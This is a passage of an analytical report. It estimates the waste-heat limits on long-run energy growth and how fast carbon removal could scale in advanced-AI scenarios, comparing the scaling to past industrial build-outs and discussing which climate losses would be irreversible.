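These are calculations of what would happen if growth never slowed, not forecasts. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model how waste heat damages the economy that produces it. They assume that technology improves by 1.9% a year while the heat released per unit of output falls by only 0.4%. Under these assumptions, waste heat reduces output per person by less than 1% in 2100 but by 98% in 2500, compared with an economy without heat damage. Growth slows towards 0.4% a year, the rate at which heat per unit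 of output falls.

The modeled economy stagnates instead of collapsing, partly because the model has no tipping points. The results also suggest that if output kept doubling every year, heat per unit of output would have to keep halving every year to hold the temperature steady, but physical work always takes some energy.

### Solar power

Solar panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the planet anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe. That is too strong for solar power, because panels are usually darker than the ground beneath them and absorb light that would otherwise have gone back to space. The extra heat for each unit of electricity is roughly

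(ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) / panel efficiency.

If a solar panel reflects 10% of sunlight and turns 20% into electricity, placing it on pale desert that reflects 35% adds 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity. On darker ground that reflects 15%, it adds only 0.25 units. A nuclear power station releases about three units, counting the heat from using the electricity. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives at most 0.3 units for solar power, but it assumes perfectly efficient panels, and they describe the result as a lower bound.

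Solar power would still work very well at the scale of climate repair. The 60,000 GW of panels needed to replace fossil fuels would warm the planet by only about 0.01°C, even if all of them were in pale deserts. Burning the fossil fuels they replaced would cause more warming than that every year.

At six doublings, solar farms would cover about a fifth of the world's land. In the desert example, their colour would add about 3 watts per square metre of heating, more than today's greenhouse gases do. Binder's short-lived panels could supply about 6,000 TW if they covered all land, so a solar economy would run out of land after about eight doublings.

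### Reflecting sunlight and moving industry to space

Particles in the stratosphere could offset waste heat as well as greenhouse warming. At the rate assumed earlier, offsetting the waste heat from six doublings of non-solar energy use would take about 20 Mt of sulphur dioxide a year. Two more doublings would raise that to 80 Mt, as much as industry now emits, and the real amount would probably be larger because each extra tonne cools less. Particles could allow a few doublings, but they would also reduce the output of solar panels by dimming sunlight. Even blocking all sunlight would offset only about 12 or 13 doublings in total.

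A war that grounded the aircraft might also shut down much of industry, so some of the waste heat would stop along with the cooling. Termination shock could therefore be milder than if the cooling had been offsetting the same amount of greenhouse warming, unless the factories kept running.

Moving industry off the planet could allow far more growth. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing, and note that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of data centres. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

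Machines in space can cool themselves only by radiation, because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact. Zhu and Zhu expect large orbital data centres to need radiators covering several square kilometres. A panel at 60°C that radiates from both sides gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt of computing needs about 0.8 square kilometres of panel. Moving 1,280 TW into space would take about a million square kilometres of radiators, roughly the area of Egypt.

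Zhu and Zhu also warn that rocket launches add heat to the Earth. A large rocket might burn 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of equipment. If a data centre weighed 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it used, about two months of running in space would keep as much heat off the planet as its launch released, so the launch heat is a minor objection.

Computing is the industry best suited to moving into space, because its results can be sent back to Earth by radio or laser. Power beamed down from space would still end up as heat on the ground. Carbon capture plants and houses have to stay on Earth, because the plants need its air and people live here. Moving industry to space is therefore a plausible solution for later doublings, but it would help little with the first few, when most of the new industry would be making things for use on Earth.

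### Using less energy, or stopping growth

Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will save more energy than it uses by planning better shipping routes, reducing bureaucracy and preventing wars. They suggest a case in which each joule spent on computing avoids ten joules of waste elsewhere. Such savings can't exceed the 20 TW that people use now, so even eliminating all of today's energy use would offset only the first doubling.

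Energy use on Earth could also stop growing after everyone has become rich. On Binder's figures, four doublings would give the world 16 times today's energy, probably enough for everyone to live like a wealthy American. If none of that energy came from sunlight, the waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.5°C, which is serious, but modest solar geoengineering could offset it.

Competition between countries is a reason to doubt that growth would stop in time. Waste heat warms the whole planet, so a country that doubled its industry once more would get all of the extra power and suffer only part of the extra warming. Zhu and Zhu make a weaker argument, rejecting any deliberate halt as contrary to the nature of life because living systems that stop adapting die out. An economy can keep changing without using more energy each year, as a forest does.

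## How fast removal could grow and how soon the climate would respond

Available land limits how much CO2 forests can remove, so fast growth in removal would have to come from novel methods. These now remove 0.002 Gt of CO2 a year and would have to grow roughly 5,000-fold to reach 10 Gt a year.

### Twelve doublings

A 5,000-fold increase takes 12.3 doublings. If removal grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years needed is

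t = ln(5,000) / ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years to reach 1 Gt | Years to reach 10 Gt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 34 | 47 |
| 40% (today's rate) | 2.1 years | 18 | 25 |
| 100% | 1 year | 9 | 12 |

Novel removal is already growing 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Binder's automated economy would grow at roughly the same rate if it avoided fossil fuels. Robots would therefore speed up the growth of removal only if it took a rising share of what they produced.

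Even growth of 40% a year will be hard to sustain. Edwards and colleagues estimate that existing projects and those under construction will have a capacity of 8.4 million tonnes a year in 2030, which implies growth of about 33% a year. Two international campaigns aim for 30 million and 100 million tonnes a year by then, respectively, which would require growth of 57% and 86% a year from the 2023 level. Lithium-ion battery storage and internet traffic have grown faster than that, so Edwards and colleagues call the goals ambitious but not unprecedented.

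Most of today's growth comes from biochar and bioenergy, which would run short of plant matter long before 10 Gt. Direct air capture has more room to grow but starts much smaller. It captured only about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, according to *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050* (Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues, 2026), so reaching 10 Gt would take about 20 doublings.

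Zurbriggen and colleagues modelled what would happen if direct air capture started from the plants planned for 2030 and then grew as fast as an older technology had. At the growth rate of liquefied natural gas, 4% a year, the median result for 2050 was about 20 million tonnes of CO2 a year. It was 70 million at ammonia's rate of 11% and 250 million at wind power's rate of 20%. Strong policy support raised the wind case to about 1.6 billion tonnes, mostly because it started with ten times as much capacity in 2030. Without that extra starting capacity, firmer long-term demand raised the 2050 figure by only 1 to 5%.

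Edwards and colleagues also use ammonia as a comparison, but they project growth of about 32% a year, which brings novel removal to 2.2 Gt by 2050, about 30 times as much. Most of the difference comes from how each team measured ammonia's growth, so such comparisons are a weak guide to timing. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues, 2026) gives direct air capture a 4 to 6% chance of reaching the gigatonne scale by mid-century. These studies extend past patterns and don't include advanced AI.

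### Taking capacity from other industries

The doubling arithmetic assumes an industry can grow only from its own base, but a government could move factories, workers and money into removal from elsewhere, much as governments have redirected industry in wartime. The table compares several fast build-outs. Its growth rates for electric cars, world solar and ammonia are implied by Edwards and colleagues' projections.

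| Build-out | Starting size | Growth per year | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, 1939–44 | 2,100 a year | 115% | Government orders and money, car makers' factories |
| Chinese solar, 2010–15 | 1 GW | 110% | Export factories, a guaranteed price for power |
| Electric cars, from 2008 | a few thousand sales a year | 86% | Existing car industry, subsidies, cheaper batteries |
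| Chinese solar, 2015–25 | 43 GW | 39% | Falling costs, state targets, cheap loans |
| World solar, 2004–24 | 4 GW | 37% | European subsidies, then mass production in China |
| Ammonia, 1913–38 | one German plant | 32% | Wartime need for explosives, then fertiliser |
| French nuclear, 1974–85 | 15 TWh a year | 28% | One state utility, standard designs, public borrowing |

American aircraft production rose 45-fold in five years, to about 96,000 planes in 1944. The aircraft makers could not have done this by reinvesting their own profits. The government paid for new plants, stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and had car makers build engines and bombers instead. At its peak, the war took about 40% of the country's output. Even with that priority, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, begun in 1941, did not reach a bomber an hour until 1944.

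Such growth is rare. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) examines 11 exceptionally fast build-outs. Apart from Covid vaccinations, only American war production grew by more than 100% a year. Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C* adds that no energy technology has kept doubling every year.

Chinese solar between 2010 and 2015 supports the case for moving capacity, although it looks like an exception. In 2010 China already made about half the world's solar panels and exported nearly all of them. When the government guaranteed a price for solar power in 2011, the factories could sell the same panels at home. Growth fell to 39% a year once China had a large solar fleet.

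French nuclear power had the slowest growth in the table, but it may be the closest match for a liquid-solvent capture plant, which is also a large, complex installation. The state utility ordered nearly identical reactors in series, and few people outside the government could block them. Solid-sorbent machines are more like solar panels or cars because factories can mass-produce them. Novel removal would reach 3.4 Gt a year by 2037 if it grew as electric cars did, or 1.1 Gt a year by 2045 if it grew as solar panels did.

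Removal would have to draw investment and workers from other industries. The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year. A tenth of that would pay for about 2,300 plants like Stratos at its original price, enough to add 1.15 Gt of yearly capacity. At that pace, reaching 10 Gt a year would take under nine years, even if construction never sped up and costs never fell. Labour would be a smaller problem. Edwards and colleagues cite an American analysis in which removing 0.1 Gt a year supports 95,000 to 130,000 jobs, so removing 10 Gt a year might need 10 to 13 million workers, about a third as many as clean energy already employs.

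The 12.3 doublings are therefore not a physical minimum. The bigger difference from the wartime case is that the United States knew how to build working aircraft and badly wanted them. Stratos has not yet started, Mammoth has spent 18 months under repair, and hardly anyone is required to buy what they produce. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* notes that an earlier wave of carbon capture plans largely failed about ten years ago.

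### Three timetables

The following cases start in the year advanced AI arrives, when novel removal is assumed to still be about 0.002 Gt a year. The growth rates are judgements based on the build-outs and delays described earlier, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | Growth of removal | Reaches 1 Gt a year | Reaches 10 Gt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gains only | 40% a year up to 1 Gt, then 20% | year 19 | year 31 |
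| Automated industry, ordinary politics | 40% for six years, then doubling yearly up to 1 Gt, then doubling every two years | year 12 | year 19 |
| Automated industry, full political backing | First 0.2 Gt of capacity in year 3, with construction doubling every year after that | year 5 | year 8 |

If advanced AI arrived in 2030, the world would reach 10 Gt a year in 2061, 2049 or 2038.

**Research gains only.** AI designs cheaper and more reliable plants, but people still build them and governments pay for them reluctantly. Better designs keep growth at 40% for longer than past technologies would suggest, but growth then slows, as solar's has. The benefit of a much better invention would be limited by how much CO2 the industry could remove each year. *The Geoengineering Put (2026)*, an economic model of the risks of solar geoengineering, includes a breakthrough that makes removal almost free,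 but the stock of CO2 still falls slowly because the model caps annual removal.

**Automated industry with ordinary politics.** Removal grows slowly for the first six years because robot factories offer investors much better returns than capture plants, and the first large storage projects are still going through hearings and lawsuits. Removal then becomes cheap enough for a few large countries to pay for it alone. Growth slows again after 1 Gt because developers have to find many more storage sites and communities willing to accept them. If governments waited ten more years to start paying, removal would reach 10 Gt nearly ten years later, and if they never paid, it might stay at a few tens of millions of tonnes.

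**Automated industry with full backing.** In this scenario, governments treat removal as a war effort. They spend two years choosing designs, converting factories and drilling test wells, then finish 400 plants the size of Stratos in the third year. The number built doubles each year after that, reaching about 12,800 in the eighth. If each doubling of the total number built cut costs by about 20%, the eighth year's plants would cost around $4.4 trillion, less than 4% of today's world output. In Binder's model, electricity generation quadruples in six years, which would be enough to run them if removal had priority over other new industries.

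The third case is faster than any build-out in the table, and it requires governments to order thousands of plants before the first ones have run for long. A fault like Mammoth's would then affect all of them, and fixing it could easily add two years. Without robots, even an emergency programme would be far slower. *Emergency deployment of direct air capture* models wartime-style spending of 1.2 to 1.9% of world output each year from 2025. The programme removes 2.2 to 2.3 Gt a year in 2050 and 13 to 20 Gt in 2075. Warming still reaches 2.4 to 2.5°C in 2100, because emissions policies in the model follow current trends.

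That result also applies to the faster cases. If the world still emitted 43 Gt a year, removing 10 Gt would only slow the warming by about a quarter. The timetable for removal therefore matters much less if clean energy arrives late. In the most ambitious scenarios, delaying emission cuts by ten years adds 164 Gt to the removal needed this century, according to an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Carbon removal will need to grow faster than solar power*. An industry removing 10 Gt a year would need about 16 years to remove that much.

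### Cooling at 10 and at 100 gigatonnes a year

At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, net removal of 10 Gt a year takes about 22 years to cool the planet by 0.1°C. If other emissions had ended by the time removal reached that rate, the first 0.1°C of cooling would arrive around year 30 in the fastest case and year 53 in the slowest. Quick repair would therefore require the industry to keep growing beyond 10 Gt a year, even if it reached that rate quickly.

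Going from 10 to 100 Gt a year takes only 3.3 more doublings. The automated industry with full backing could reach 100 Gt a year in year 11 if construction kept doubling every year, and the one with ordinary politics could reach it in year 25. With today's designs, removing 100 Gt a year would use 200,000 TWh of electricity annually, six times what the world generates now. At that rate, underground storage would reach its prudent limit of 1,460 Gt in less than 15 years.

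At 100 Gt a year, the simple rule gives 0.1°C of cooling in 2.2 years and 0.3°C in 6.6. The real cooling would lag because the ocean has to lose heat too. With the four-year response time used earlier for solar geoengineering, the first 0.1°C would take about five years and 0.3°C about ten. These times are probably slightly too long, since very fast removal would lower the CO2 concentration before the ocean could release much of its stored CO2. The planet would cool by up to 0.045°C a year, faster than it is now warming.

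Climate models support the rule at lower rates. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) ran ten models through the same experiment in *flat10MIP*. The simulations added 37 Gt of CO2 a year for 100 years, close to today's emissions. Over the next 100 years they gradually shifted to net removal of 37 Gt a year, then continued at that rate for another century until they had removed all the CO2 they had added.

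The temperature fell roughly in proportion to the total removed, with an uncertainty of about 10% of the expected response, and the models showed no consistent tendency to cool less than they had warmed. But by the end, individual models ranged from 0.5°C warmer than before the experiment to 0.7°C cooler. Warming peaked anywhere from 33 years before net zero to 7 years after it. Removal at 100 Gt a year is well outside the range of this experiment, so its effects are less certain.

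### What the ocean and land would give back

If machines lowered the CO2 concentration in the air, the ocean would at first absorb less CO2 than it does now, then start releasing it once the concentration fell far enough. Land would respond similarly. Extra CO2 helps many plants grow, so they would store less carbon as the concentration fell, while decaying organic matter in warm soils would keep releasing carbon.

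Land and ocean now take up about half of what people emit, so over several decades they might offset roughly half of what machines remove. Without this offset, lowering the concentration from 428 ppm to 350 ppm would require removing about 600 Gt of CO2, at 7.8 Gt per ppm. If they offset half, it would take 1,200 Gt, or 120 years at 10 Gt a year. *Scientific Case for Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change to Protect Young People (2011)* gives an even less favourable early estimate, in which extracting 50 ppm leaves the concentration only about 15 ppm lower after a century, mainly because the ocean releases CO2.

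This release does not lengthen the 22 years, because the temperature rule already accounts for it. It matters mostly for concentration targets and ocean acidification.

The release could also continue long after the removal stopped. When Sanderson and colleagues had removed all the CO2 they had added, the ocean still held 440 to 810 Gt more than at the start, while the land held about the same or somewhat less. The air must therefore have held less CO2 than at the start, and the ocean would keep releasing CO2 into it for centuries. Jeltsch-Thömmes (2020) similarly finds that people would have to keep removing CO2 to stay at a target after reaching it, especially if the climate is very sensitive or the overshoot is large.

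The land's response is harder to predict. *Multi-century dynamics of the climate and carbon cycle (2022)* follows six models to 2300, and in all of them the land stops being a net carbon sink, even in the scenario with large net removal. Thawing permafrost could make this worse, because microbes turn the plant remains in it into CO2 and methane. Plants would take far longer to store that carbon again than the thaw would take to release it.

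*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* warns that strong feedbacks like these could keep the planet warming when people expect it to cool. To guard against this, the world might need the ability to remove several hundred gigatonnes more than planned. Removing an extra 300 Gt would take 30 years at 10 Gt a year but three years at 100 Gt a year, which is a good reason for a larger industry than the central estimate requires.

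### What would not come back

Many effects of warming are reversible. *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* notes that, in climate models, removing CO2 can undo much of climate change, provided the warming hasn't crossed certain thresholds. Heatwaves would become less common as the average temperature fell. But the deep ocean and the ice respond much more slowly than the air, and some losses are permanent.

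Sea level depends on both how warm the planet gets and how long it stays warm. *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement* estimates that each decade above 1.5°C adds about 4 centimetres to the rise by 2300. Returning from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would take 66 years if we removed 10 Gt a year but about ten years at 100 Gt, so the faster rate would avoid roughly 22 centimetres of rise. That would matter a lot to coastal cities, but in every scenario in the study that passed 1.5°C, the median rise by 2300 was still at least 1.2 metres.

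Ice sheets can melt much faster than they grow. As Greenland's ice thins, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so the melting may continue even after the planet starts to cool. Snowfall adds the equivalent of only about 35 centimetres of water a year to the ice sheet, so rebuilding 1,500 metres of ice would take around 4,000 years even if none of the new snow melted. AI could not make that much snow fall any sooner, and cooling the planet below its pre-industrial temperature to help the ice survive would harm people elsewhere.

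Mountain glaciers are smaller, but *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* concludes that their losses would also last for centuries. If they did start to regrow, they would keep snow that used to melt each summer, so the rivers they feed could carry less water and some farmers downstream could face shortages.

Extinction is permanent too. Even if scientists could recreate an animal from stored DNA, they would still have to restore its habitat and the other species it depended on. Some kinds of carbon removal could cause further losses. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* warns that bioenergy plantations and new forests could replace grasslands and savannahs, which people often mistake for degraded land. An automated industry that relied on direct air capture could avoid most of that damage.
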